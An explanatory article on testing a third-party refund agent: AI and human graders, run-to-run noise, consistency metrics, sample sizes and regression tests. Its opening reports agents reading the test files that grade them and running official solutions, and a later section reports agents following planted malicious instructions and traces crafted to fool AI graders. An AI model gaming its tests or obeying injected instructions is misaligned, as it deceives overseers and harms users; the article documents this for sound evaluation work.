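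Some of the 16 are debatable. In one task, the agent had to find fabricated references in a bibliography, and the assessors counted a DuckDuckGo web search as unrelated because the task hadn't asked for one. Others might call the search a sensible attempt after the agent's earlier lookups had failed. All three runs of this task passed, but in the run with the web search, the agent never confirmed its suspicions and relied mainly on odd-looking identifiers. The six pairings in which an agent read the test files that would grade it are harder to excuse, as are the two in which it ran the official solution instead of working out its own. All eight involved the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

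The retailer can't record files on the provider's machines, but it can run similar checks on its own log. It can check whether the agent opened orders unrelated to the request. If the agent must fetch the refund rules from the retailer, the retailer can also check whether it did so before deciding.

### Programs, AI models and people as graders

Checks on the final state of a database take little compute and return the same result every time. Their errors come from rejecting valid solutions. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a set of research tasks, partly because the grader rejected "96.12" when the reference answer was "96.124991…". After Anthropic fixed this and other faults and used a less restrictive harness, the score rose to 95%. Cao and colleagues found a similar problem in τ-bench, where some database checks penalised any change to the records even though the written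 criteria allowed the agent's alternative solution.

Rules over the trace can catch the skipped lookup. The retailer might require that the agent check for earlier refunds before making any payment, and that every refund it announces match a payment call. A rule that requires one necessary order and leaves everything else free is much less brittle than a fixed sequence of steps. But rules catch only the problems that somebody thought to write a rule for. In a separate experiment, Bühler and colleagues planted malicious instructions in the guidance, and agents carried them out in 18 runs. AgentSpy's security rules caught 14 of these and raised no false alarms in the other 32 runs. All four misses involved a script that added a hostile address to project settings inside the folder where the agent was allowed to work.

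Rules that check for particular words are even weaker. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, looked for refusals by searching traces for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". The search found a few but missed clear refusals in other traces that were worded differently.

For questions such as whether a reply clearly declines a refund, an AI grader handles varied language better. Anthropic recommends using a separate grader for each question and letting it answer "Unknown". Cao and colleagues checked their AI grader by hand and confirmed 89% of a random sample of 150 of its findings, and 94% to 95% of the airline runs it had flagged. These figures measure only false alarms, because nobody counted the violations the grader missed. The trace may also contain text that a customer or a tool put there to mislead an AI grader, so the test should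 check the database to find out whether money moved.

People are usually the standard for the other graders, but they are slow, expensive and not always consistent. A March 2026 study by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, showed both their value and their inconsistency. Four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written code changes and 47 human-written ones that the projects had accepted years earlier, without knowing which were which. Most of the AI-written changes had passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of programming tasks. The maintainers would have accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, so METR expressed the AI results as a share of that figure. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate for the AI-written changes was about 24 percentage points below the automatic pass rate, and METR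 concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that passed. Some rejections concerned style and project standards, while others were for code that broke something else or did not fix the problem.

The agents had only one attempt and could not respond to comments as a human programmer would. The models dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, so the size of the gap may well be different now. For comparing versions, METR's breakdown by model is more useful than the average. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, more changes passed the tests, but the share that the maintainers accepted hardly rose. From Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, most of the improvement was in code quality, which the tests did not measure. A retailer that used only automatic checks could overestimate an update's improvement or miss a real one.

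### Scoring the agent's calls with a small open model

The retailer can't pay people to read every trace, so it needs a way to choose which ones they read. *Proxy Confidence* (Zhao, Pandey and Misra, October 2026) sorts the traces with a small open-weight model, meaning one that anyone can download and run. Companies that sell access to leading models generally hide the probabilities from which a model draws each next word, so the method uses the small model's probabilities instead. The small model reads the same conversation and tool descriptions as the agent, plus the call the agent made.

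One version simply asks the small model whether the call is correct and compares its probabilities for "yes" and "no". Another measures how much the customer's request explains the values in the call:

score = log P(values | everything) − log P(values | everything except the request)

If the customer asks about a $45 kettle and the agent refunds $45, the request should make that amount much more likely, so the score is high. The request should make a $54 refund only slightly more likely, if at all.

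Zhao and colleagues measured success by the probability that a correct call scores higher than a wrong one, where guessing would give 0.5. On one collection of tool calls, the formula above scored 0.72 to 0.79 for three agents, which was 0.07 to 0.28 higher than each agent's stated confidence. Repeating a request and checking whether the agent makes the same call again worked poorly on two other agents, scoring 0.57 to 0.62 against 0.72 to 0.77 for the small model, because 94% to 96% of the repeated calls were identical. The study's most striking result, 0.825 against 0.598 on hard programming problems, came from a large open model. Across five collections, the small model's yes-or-no answer beat the agents' stated confidence by only 0.022 on average.

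The method typically takes 123 to 159 milliseconds per call on one graphics card, and it helps reviewers decide where to look. The researchers planted one error in each trace and allowed only one call to be reviewed. Choosing that call by the small model's score led to a repair 92% of the time on one collection and 65% on another, compared with roughly 40% for a random choice.

The method has two serious limits for the refund agent. Zhao and colleagues gave the small model everything the agent had read, but the retailer can't see the provider's hidden instructions and would have to supply its own refund rules in their place. The method also judges the calls the agent made, so it is poor at detecting missing ones. The researchers reported that it failed as a call-by-call score on τ-bench's successor, where most errors are omissions. That benchmark covers customer service, the closest work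 in the study to the retailer's. The retailer therefore still needs a rule that checks the trace for skipped lookups.

### Measuring agreement with people

Before relying on an AI grader, the retailer should have an employee label a sample of traces without seeing the grader's verdicts. Suppose the sample contains 200 traces and gives these results:

| | Employee: pass | Employee: fail |
|---|---|---|
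| **AI grader: pass** | 172 | 8 |
| **AI grader: fail** | 8 | 12 |

The two agree on 184 of 200 traces, or 92%. That sounds good until you notice that a grader which passed everything would agree on 90%. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if both assigned verdicts at random in the same proportions. Each passes 90% of the traces, so *p*ₑ = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and κ = 0.10 / 0.18, or about 0.56. Perfect agreement gives κ = 1, and the grader that passes everything gets 0.

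The retailer should also check how well the grader detects failures. It caught 12 of the 20 runs that the employee marked as failures. With so few failures, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 80%, so the retailer should add more traces of the rare kinds that matter most, as Dubois and colleagues advise. Percentages from that sample won't describe ordinary traffic unless the retailer reweights them to match how often each kind of trace normally occurs. A second employee should label some of the same traces, since disagreement between the two employees suggests that the scoring rule is vague, not that the grader is faulty.

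### When the grader changes

An AI grader from an outside company can change, just as the agent can. If the pass rate falls, the agent may have got worse or the grader may have become stricter.

The retailer also cannot assume that newer graders are stricter. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had older and newer versions of three open-weight models score the same research proposals. The newer Qwen model was more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation, and the evidence on Gemma was inconclusive. The newer Mistral model gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it wrote a different, specific justification for each. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined five version changes in models that score essays. All five changed how harsh the scores were, in no consistent direction. Zhang and Yang recommend testing a new grader on about 200 scores before using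 it. If all scores have moved by a similar amount, a correction is enough. If the scores now rank the material differently, the user needs to score the old material again. If most scores are now the same, the new grader is unusable for that job.

The simplest protection is to download an open-weight grader and keep it. The retailer should also keep the grader's instructions, its settings and the program that runs it. Rewording the instructions partly fixed the Mistral model's problem, so even small edits can affect grading. An open model may be less capable than the best rented one, but the retailer can use the agreement table to check whether it is good enough for questions about refund replies.

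The retailer can use stored traces to tell whether a change in the pass rate came from the grader or the agent. Suppose the pass rate was 94% in March and 88% in April, and the retailer regrades the March traces with April's grader. If they now score 88%, the grader probably explains the drop. If they still score 94%, the cause lies elsewhere, most likely in the agent. Inspect, open-source testing software from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), supports this regrading, and UK AISI's *Scoring Workflow* includes code that scores one stored log with four different grader models. The command described in UK AISI's *inspect score* reuses the model settings in the log unless the user names others. The retailer should therefore name the exact grader, because an alias saved in March could select a newer model in April.

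If the retailer has to use a rented grader, it can mix traces that people have already labelled into the grader's daily work. The traces and their labels never change, so any shift in their scores must come from the grader (Li, 2026, *Who Drifted*). When Li replaced one Gemini grader with another partway through a stream of scores, the method correctly identified the grader as the cause in all 60 runs. When Li made the grader's instructions stricter instead, the method was right in 110 of 120 runs. The labelled traces have to appear often enough to reveal the change in the grader before its new scores set off an alarm about the agent.

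A frozen grader still needs fresh labels from time to time. *PromptOps* (2026) points out that its agreement with people can fall because the cases it grades have changed. If the retailer starts selling furniture, its customers will write about missing screws and failed deliveries, and the 200 labelled traces about kettles and lamps won't show how well the grader scores replies to those messages.

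## Measuring how much the agent varies when nothing has changed

The retailer will rarely get the same results twice, even with a fixed grader and freshly restored copies of its systems. The agent might pass 84 of 100 cases on Monday and 79 on Tuesday. If the provider had released an update on Monday night, the retailer would probably blame the update for the drop, which could easily be due to chance. The retailer therefore has to measure the noise floor, which is how much results differ between repeated runs when nothing has changed.

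### Why identical requests get different results

The software that runs a language model usually picks each token at random, weighted by the probabilities the model assigns. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most probable token, so in theory the same request gets the same reply every time.

A model can give different replies to the same request even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a 2025 test in which the company sent an open model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

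Replies vary because computers round the numbers they add, so the order of addition can change the total. For example, adding 10²⁰ to 0.1 and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but cancelling the two large numbers first gives 0.1. A server processes requests from many users together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of addition. Traffic from other companies can therefore change the reply that the retailer's customer gets. Only the company that runs the model can rewrite the calculations so that batch size has no effect. When Thinking Machines did this, all 1,000 replies were identical, but a separate speed test took 42 seconds instead of 26.

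Different hardware has a similar effect. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four small models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. In one example, the probability of the next word was 49.75% for "know" and 43.91% for "have" on one set-up, but on another "have" was ahead by 0.01 percentage points. Across the 12 combinations, one reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points on a set of 30 competition problems and about 1 point on a set of 500. Most of that difference comes from the size of the sets, since one problem in 30 is worth more than 3 points.

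In an agent, such small differences can grow from one step to the next. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs by coding agents, taking each of 12 set-ups through the same 500 tasks ten times. The best and worst passes of a single set-up differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and setting the temperature to zero did not reliably narrow the gap. In one pair of runs, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens, then continued with "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. The first run searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole folder and solved the task. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, found the most variation on tasks that span several applications. The retailer can likewise expect the most variation in its more complicated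 refund cases.

Time limits add more variation. A run that exceeds the limit fails even if the agent was about to finish, and its speed depends partly on how busy the provider's servers are. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) mentions that pass rates seem to vary with the time of day, probably for this reason, though the company hasn't measured the effect.

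Some of the variation starts on the retailer's side. If an employee rewrites the help page that the agent consults, or a courier's tracking website goes down, results can change even though the provider's software hasn't. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) says that some public coding tests needed repair because outside services limited how many requests the scoring program could make. The retailer can freeze the pages it owns and log the responses from sites and services it doesn't own.

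### How far infrastructure alone can move a score

In the clearest published measurement of this, Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a public set of command-line tasks, with the same Claude model and harness but six different limits on memory and processing power. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than with the strictest one.

Two effects produced that gap. With up to three times the recommended resources, fewer runs crashed (2.1% instead of 5.8%), but the success rate hardly changed because most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, the agent could use methods that had been impossible, such as installing large software packages, so the test became easier. On SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory, five times the memory raised scores by only 1.54 points. *Position* (2026) cites more than 200,000 SWE-bench runs by the AI company AI21,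 in which computing resources, scheduling software and random seeds all noticeably changed the pass rate, even though the model and harness stayed the same. Terminal-Bench has since used Anthropic's method to recalibrate its limits, and version 4.0 gives every task eight hours.

The refund agent doesn't run on the retailer's computers, so memory limits matter less. But if the copied order system runs on a weaker server than the original, slow replies may cause the agent to give up or try again. The retailer should make the copies about as fast as the originals and record response times with every run.

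### Measures of consistency

A pass rate doesn't show whether an agent fails the same cases each time or different ones. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues proposed twelve metrics for this and related questions. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on GAIA, a set of 165 general-assistant tasks that involve web browsing and files, and on 26 airline tasks from τ-bench with verified answers. They ran each task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it.

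Their measure of outcome consistency is

*C*ₒᵤₜ = (1/*T*) Σ (2*p*ₜ − 1)²

where *T* is the number of tasks and *p*ₜ is the share of runs that pass task *t*. A task that the agent passes 90% of the time scores (1.8 − 1)² = 0.64, and one that it passes half the time scores 0. A task that it always fails scores 1, because the agent is perfectly consistent about failing. The score therefore has to be read alongside the pass rate. On Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which displays the study's results, the least accurate agent passes 16.7% of tasks and has an outcome consistency of 0.80, while one that passes 50.3% has only 0.55.

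Anyone who reuses this metric should use the researchers' corrected formula. According to Princeton University, an early version gave 0 to every task whose runs were not unanimous. The score also depends on the number of runs. With five runs, a task that the agent truly passes half the time will score 0.2 on average instead of 0, because the share of passes in so few runs strays from one half by chance. With ten runs, the average would be 0.1. The retailer should therefore compare only scores from the same number of runs.

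Two further metrics compare the actions in each pair of runs. One looks at how often the agent used each type of action, in any order:

mix consistency = 1 − average JSD(*P*, *Q*)

JSD(*P*, *Q*) = ½ KL(*P*‖*M*) + ½ KL(*Q*‖*M*), with *M* = ½(*P* + *Q*)

*P* and *Q* are the shares of each action type in the two runs, and KL(*P*‖*M*) is the sum of *P* log₂(*P*/*M*) over the action types. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, JSD, is 0 for identical shares and 1 when the runs have no action type in common. The other metric looks at the order:

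order consistency = 1 − average (edits / length of the longer run)

Here "edits" is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one sequence into the other. Suppose that in one run the refund agent looks up the order, checks for earlier refunds and pays. Two other runs compare with it as follows:

| Other run | Mix consistency | Order consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Checks earlier refunds, looks up the order, pays | 1.00 | 0.33 |
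| Looks up the order, pays | 0.81 | 0.67 |

The run that skips the check is dangerous, yet it scores higher on order consistency than the run with the harmless swap. These metrics measure how much the agent's route varies, not whether it is safe, so the retailer still needs its rule about checking earlier refunds before any payment. The retailer should also record which version of the formula it uses. Princeton University's *Methodology* takes the square root of the divergence and compares only successful runs, which would turn the 0.81 into 0.56.

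The fourth consistency metric measures how much cost and time vary. Three other metrics measure how well the agent copes with tool failures, changed data formats and reworded requests. Another three test whether its stated confidence matches its results, and the last two count rule violations and rate their severity.

Over the 24 months of model releases in the study, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only a little. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Outcome consistency ranged from 0.55 to 0.87 across the 15 agents. All of them were more consistent in which actions they took (0.77 to 0.90) than in the order they took them (0.58 to 0.78), and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents recovered well from tool failures, but many still had trouble when a request was reworded. The newest models in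 the study were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. All three companies have released stronger models since, so the exact scores will be more out of date than the method.

Rabanser and colleagues respond to the objection that a capable enough agent would be reliable anyway. They agree that a perfectly accurate agent is also perfectly consistent, but no current agent is close to perfect accuracy on realistic tasks. Below that level, two equally accurate agents can be very different to work with. If the refund agent always fails on orders that came in two parcels, the retailer can send those orders to an employee, but if it fails at random, the retailer can't tell which orders to send.

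The paper leaves safety out of the overall average because a rare disaster would hardly change it. To score safety, it multiplies the share of tasks with a violation by the average severity of those violations and subtracts the result from 1. An agent that does the worst possible thing on 1% of tasks would score 0.99. If safety were one of four equal parts of the average, that loss would lower the average by 0.0025. The paper instead sets a separate hard limit that allows no decline in safety. On τ-bench, the most common violations were wrong charges and refunds, so the retailer should report each forbidden action separately, outside any average.

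### More cases or more repeats

The retailer can spend 400 runs on 100 cases with four runs each, or on ten cases with 40 runs each. If it wants to know how the agent handles refund requests in general, the first choice is much better. Runs of the same case tend to succeed or fail together, so the fortieth run of the kettle case adds little to what the first few showed. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, give the variance of the average score as

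variance = *σ*ᵦ² / *n* + *σ*ᵥ² / (*nT*)

Here *n* is the number of cases, *T* is the number of runs per case, *σ*ᵦ² is the variance between cases (because some are harder), and *σ*ᵥ² is the variance between runs of the same case. Increasing *T* shrinks only the second term.

For this calculation, the retailer needs the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between cases. *EVA-Bench* (2026) ran voice agents five times on each of 213 scenarios and found a share of 27% to 31% for task completion. Mustahsan and colleagues measured 30% to 77% on GAIA. Suppose the refund agent passes 80% of runs and the share is 30%. The total variance is then 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, of which 0.048 is between cases and 0.112 is between runs of the same case.

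| | 100 cases × 4 runs | 10 cases × 40 runs |
|---|---|---|
| **Variance between cases** | 0.048 / 100 = 0.00048 | 0.048 / 10 = 0.0048 |
| **Variance between runs** | 0.112 / 400 = 0.00028 | 0.112 / 400 = 0.00028 |
| **Standard error** | 2.8 points | 7.1 points |
| **Equivalent number of independent runs** | about 210 | about 31 |

A formula that treats all 400 runs as independent would give 2.0 points in both columns. Mustahsan and colleagues also include that formula for confidence intervals, but it is wrong whenever cases differ in difficulty.

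If the retailer only compares the agent with itself on the same fixed cases, differences in difficulty between cases largely cancel out. Both plans then have the same noise between runs, but the smaller battery would miss any change that affects only requests unlike its ten cases.

Given the same numbers, chance alone could explain the drop from 84 to 79. If each of the 100 cases is run once a day, two days' scores will typically differ by about 4.7 points by chance (the square root of 2 × 0.112 / 100). Comparing two five-day averages reduces that to about 2.1 points, provided that conditions don't vary from day to day.

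### Recording the baseline

The baseline is the stored set of results that the retailer will compare later versions against. Running the battery once is not enough to establish it. *ORAgentBench* (2026) ran one coding agent three times on the same planning and scheduling problems. Of 32 easy problems, the agent solved 18 at least once but only seven every time. A single run would have recorded each of the other 11 as either solved or unsolved, without showing that the agent's results varied.

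The retailer could reasonably run each of its 100 cases once a day for ten days, at different hours and including a weekend. Running them all ten times in one afternoon would cost the same, but every run would share that afternoon's traffic and perhaps the same servers. Anthropic also recommends spreading tests over several times and days.

Most of the noise will come from a minority of cases. Nguyen (2026), in *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, reran an unchanged coding agent on 128 tasks, and its score moved by 1.17 points. The agent failed 83 tasks in all eight runs and passed ten in all eight, so all the movement came from the other 35. If the retailer can do extra runs, it will learn most about its noise floor by rerunning the cases that sometimes pass and sometimes fail.

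The retailer also needs to decide how to treat broken runs before it sees any results. *Accelerate Bench* (2026) excludes runs that an outside service interrupted but counts those in which the agent ran out of memory. Mustahsan and colleagues counted every timeout as a wrong answer, because a user would experience it as one. The retailer could repeat a run if its copy of the database crashed, and count the run as a failure if the provider's agent never replied. It should report failures to reply separately, so that an outage at the provider isn't mistaken for a change in refund decisions.

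The retailer then runs an A/A test, which compares two sets of results from the same version of the agent, so every reported difference is a false alarm. It divides the ten days into two groups of five and applies the comparison it plans to use after an update. It should keep each day's runs together, because they may share the same conditions. The retailer repeats the comparison for all 126 ways to divide the days. The share that reports a change is the false alarm rate, and if it is too high, the retailer raises the threshold.

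*Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation* (2026) shows how often an untested comparison can raise false alarms. The paper split the users of an unchanged agent into two halves and compared them on seven metrics, counting each turn of conversation as a separate observation. At least one metric raised a false alarm in 98% of the splits. Seven independent metrics would have done so in about 28% of splits at that threshold, so most of the false alarms arose because turns by the same user resemble each other and a few heavy users can shift a metric's overall rate. When the paper instead treated each user as one unit and set the thresholds on half of the splits, the false alarm rate on the other half was 4.5%.

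The retailer's false alarm rate will be approximate because all 126 splits reuse the same ten days. A second baseline some weeks later gives a better check if the agent's version is still the same. From outside, the retailer can't be sure that the version is the same, or even that nothing changed during the first ten days, but it can compare the first five days with the last five. If they differ more than the two halves of almost all the other splits, the agent may have changed partway through, and the retailer should ask the provider about this before relying on the baseline. The next section uses the false alarm rate to choose a significance test and a number of runs.

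### Storing the baseline before an update

All this has to happen before the update, because the provider may replace the old agent for every customer on the same day. Nobody outside the provider could then run the old version again, as they could with an open model whose weights they can download. *InfraBench* (2026), a test of agents that manage computer systems, left out services that switch between models without notice, because nobody could have reproduced the results. The retailer has to test such an agent because it depends on one, and the traces it has stored may be the only evidence of how the old version behaved.

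The retailer should keep complete traces as well as scores, because a list of passes and failures won't show later whether the old agent used to check for earlier refunds. With each run, the retailer should store the date and hour, any version label or effort setting that the provider reports, and the response times. It should also keep the exact versions of the refund rules, the test cases, the copied systems, the simulated customer and the grader.

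Terminal-Bench's numbering system is a useful model for changes to the battery. A change to a task or its environment raises the first number, and the agents have to run again. A change to the scoring raises the second, and regrading the stored runs is enough. A change to the documentation raises the third, and old results remain valid. Changes that require new runs are harder for the retailer, because the agent that produced the baseline may be gone. The retailer should make these changes while the current version of the agent is still running, and collect a new baseline for the changed cases immediately.

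## Comparing the agent before and after an update

Suppose the provider announces that the refund agent will move to a new model next month. The retailer has a baseline of 1,000 runs (100 cases run once a day for ten days) and wants to know whether the new version does worse. The two versions' scores will almost certainly differ, because the agent's results vary even when nothing has changed. The retailer should therefore decide how to judge the difference before it sees any new results, since anyone who chooses a threshold afterwards can usually find one that the result crosses.

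### The margin, the error rates and the verdict

The retailer first decides the smallest drop in the pass rate that would matter to it. If it receives 2,000 refund requests a month and its test cases resemble them, a drop of five percentage points means about 100 more mishandled requests a month. If its employees could correct 40 of those but not 100, five points is a sensible margin.

The retailer then chooses a false alarm rate and a level of power. Researchers usually allow a false alarm rate of 5%. Power is the probability that the test reports a change of a given size when that change has happened. At the usual 80%, the retailer would miss one in five drops of exactly that size. If a false alarm takes an afternoon of reading traces and a missed drop costs thousands of dollars in wrong refunds, the retailer could accept more false alarms in return for more power.

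If the provider keeps the old version available for a few weeks, the retailer should alternate test runs between the two versions during the same hours, so that busy servers or a broken courier website will affect both. If the provider replaces the old version immediately, the retailer has to compare the new version with the stored baseline, and a change in conditions since the baseline was recorded may look like a change in the agent.

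From the results, the retailer calculates a 95% confidence interval for the drop, which is the range of drops that fit the results reasonably well. With a margin of five points, the verdict could be any of these:

| 95% interval for the drop (a minus sign means an improvement) | Verdict |
|---|---|
| 2 to 12 points | Changed |
| −2 to 3 points | Not changed beyond the margin |
| −3 to 9 points | Undecided |

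An interval from 1 to 4 points also counts as "not changed beyond the margin", although the retailer should still record the small drop.

People easily mistake an undecided result for evidence that nothing has changed, so Bhardwaj gives AgentAssay a third verdict, "inconclusive", in addition to pass and fail. If an agent must pass 85% of runs and is passing 90%, the verdict is inconclusive after 50 and 100 runs, and a pass after 200.

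AgentAssay's rule is less strict. It reports a pass when the difference is not statistically significant and the test had enough power. Suppose the margin is ten points, and the old version passes 180 of 200 runs while the new one passes 170. The p-value, which is the probability of seeing a drop at least this large by chance, is about 0.07, and the test had about 88% power to detect a ten-point drop. A retailer that had asked for 80% power would therefore get a pass. The interval rule would give "undecided", because the 95% interval runs from an improvement of 1.5 points to a drop of 11.5, so a drop larger than the margin is still possible.

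### How many runs

The standard formula for the number of independent runs of each version is

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ is the old pass rate and *p*₂ is the lower rate the retailer wants to be able to detect. The value of *z*₁ depends on the false alarm rate and is 1.96 for a two-sided test at 5%, which can detect changes in either direction. The value of *z*₂ depends on the power and is 0.84 for 80%. For a fall from 90% to 80%, *n* = 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.16) / 0.01 = 196.

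Fewer runs are enough if the retailer treats the old pass rate as exactly known. When it measures both rates, chance affects both of them and so adds to the error in the difference twice. With an exact baseline, chance affects only the new rate, and the formula becomes

*n* = [*z*₁√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) + *z*₂√(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

| Fall in the pass rate | Runs of each version, both measured | Runs of the new version, old rate exactly known |
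|---|---|---|
| 90% to 80% | about 196 | about 86 |
| 90% to 85% | about 680 | about 320 |
| 90% to 88% | about 3,840 | about 1,860 |

A large baseline gives a close estimate of the old rate. With 1,000 stored runs, the retailer would need about 93 new ones to detect a fall from 90% to 80%, if conditions have stayed the same.

Ruling out a drop also takes many runs. If the agent still passes 90% of the time, the retailer needs about 565 runs of each version for an 80% chance that the interval will exclude a drop of five percentage points.

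Bhardwaj states that detecting a ten-point drop in pass rate takes about 100 runs per scenario, with a 5% false alarm rate and 90% power. But at a pass rate of 90%, the paper's first sample-size formula gives 190 runs, and its formula for comparing two versions gives 214 runs of each. About 100 runs would be enough for a one-sided test, which looks only for a decline, if the baseline pass rate were known exactly. If both pass rates are instead estimated from 100 runs each, the one-sided test has about 64% power. For frequent testing, Bhardwaj recommends at most 30 runs per scenario and considers this adequate for detecting 15-point drops. With 30 runs of each version, a one-sided test would miss a drop from 90% to 75% slightly more than half the time.

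These numbers are also why the retailer should judge the battery as a whole, not each case separately. AgentAssay's example has 50 scenarios with 100 runs each. Those 5,000 runs would cost $25,000 to $75,000 at the paper's price of $5 to $15 for a complex run. The retailer can get its 196 runs by running 100 cases about twice each. It won't learn much about the kettle case alone, but it will have a usable answer about refunds in general.

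### Comparing each case with itself

The formulas above treat the two sets of results as unrelated, although the same cases appear in both. A hard case tends to fail under either version, so comparing each case with itself removes much of the noise. Suppose the 180 and 170 passes came from 200 different refund cases, each run once on each version:

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
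| **Old version passes** | 166 | 14 |
| **Old version fails** | 4 | 16 |

An ordinary two-sided test, which uses only the totals, gives a p-value of about 0.13. McNemar's test uses only the 18 cases whose result changed. If the update made no difference, each of these was equally likely to change in either direction, like a coin toss. The probability of four or fewer heads in 18 tosses is 4,048 / 262,144, or about 0.015. Doubling this to allow for a change in either direction gives a p-value of 0.03. The 95% interval for the drop is now 0.9 to 9.1 points, so with a margin of five points the verdict is "changed", although the size of the drop remains uncertain.

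How much pairing helps depends on how steady the agent is. If *d* is the share of cases whose result changes and *δ* is the drop, the number of cases needed is

*n* = [*z*₁√*d* + *z*₂√(*d* − *δ*²)]² / *δ*²

In the example, the result changed in 9% of the cases. At that rate, the retailer would need about 280 cases to detect a five-point drop, compared with about 680 runs of each version without pairing. If the agent were more erratic and 15% of the results changed, the retailer would need about 470 cases.

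A retailer that runs each case several times should calculate the change in each case's pass rate, then test whether the average change differs from zero. It shouldn't enter every pair of runs into McNemar's test, because with five runs per version, one case that went from always passing to always failing would count as five separate failures.

Whichever test the retailer chooses, it should first use the A/A test on the baseline to check the chosen test's false alarm rate. A stricter threshold can bring a high rate back to 5%, but the retailer then needs more runs to make up for the lost power. If the differences between the two halves of the baseline spread 1.4 times as widely as the formula predicts, the retailer needs about twice as many runs.

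### Stopping early

Repeating an ordinary significance test after every run, and stopping as soon as it shows a significant drop, produces far too many false alarms. Bhardwaj uses Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which allows a check after every run. The retailer keeps a running score that starts at zero. To distinguish a 90% pass rate from an 80% one, it subtracts 0.118 for each pass and adds 0.693 for each failure. Each change is the natural logarithm of the result's probability at an 80% pass rate divided by its probability at 90%. For a 5% false alarm rate and a 90% chance of detecting a drop to 80%, the retailer stops and reports no regression when the score falls to −2.25, or reports a regression when it rises to 2.89.

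Twenty passes in a row are therefore enough to conclude that the agent has not regressed, and five failures in a row are enough to report a regression. Bhardwaj expects the test to take about 52 runs on average if the agent still passes 90% and 34 if it has fallen to 80%. However, the formulas in the paper give about 54 in both cases, roughly half the 100 runs that a fixed-length test would need. If the true pass rate is midway between 80% and 90%, the test takes about 80 runs on average.

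The method treats the old pass rate as exact, so the retailer first needs to measure that rate on a large baseline. The retailer should also shuffle the cases, because if the 20 easiest came first, a worse agent could pass them all and end the test before reaching the harder ones.

### Testing many things at once

The retailer counts refunds, refusals and referrals separately, and it may also want separate results for each product group and language. Suppose it makes 20 such comparisons at a 5% significance threshold. If they are independent and nothing has changed, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The probability is usually somewhat lower when the groups overlap.

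In *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, Badertdinov and Golubev (2026) measured how often real coding agents appear to differ by chance. They split repeated runs of the same agent into two halves and compared them on six measures, such as the number of actions and how often the agent ran tests. At least one measure appeared to differ in 30.5% of the splits, compared with about 26% expected from six independent tests. Three or more measures appeared to differ in only 0.8% of the splits.

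Holm's correction, which Bhardwaj also uses, limits the chance of any false alarm to 5%. The retailer sorts its 20 p-values from smallest to largest. The smallest must be no more than 0.05/20, or 0.0025, the next no more than 0.05/19, and so on until one exceeds its limit. That one and all the larger ones don't count as changes. The correction also makes real changes harder to detect. The p-value of 0.03 from the refund cases counts as a change if that was the only comparison the retailer planned, but not if it was the smallest of 20.

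The retailer can largely avoid this problem by naming one main comparison in advance and using the others to decide where to look next. If refusals seem to have got worse, it can run those cases again and test only the new results. Small groups of cases will rarely give a clear answer on their own, since ten refusal cases run twice provide only a tenth of the runs needed to detect a fall from 90% to 80%. Forbidden actions don't need this correction, because even one $260 payment without approval shows that the agent can make one, whatever the p-value.

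### A public tracker of Claude Code

MarginLab, which describes itself as independent of the model developers, tests Claude Code daily on 50 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro and publishes the results. In late January 2026, Hacker News user qwesr123 wrote in *Claude Code daily benchmarks for degradation tracking* that MarginLab's results showed a statistically significant drop of about 4% over the previous month. The baseline was 58%, and the more recent figure was 54% over 655 runs.

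MarginLab runs the tasks directly in Claude Code, without a harness of its own, and treats each result as an independent coin toss with a fixed probability of success, according to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*. Whether a four-point drop is significant depends on how the calculation treats the baseline and the repeated tasks:

| Assumption | Standard error of the drop | p-value |
|---|---|---|
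| The 58% is exact and the 655 runs are independent | 1.9 points | 0.04 |
| The 58% also comes from 655 independent runs | 2.7 points | 0.14 |
| As in the row above, but both periods use the same tasks, and half of the variance comes from differences between tasks | 1.9 points | 0.04 |
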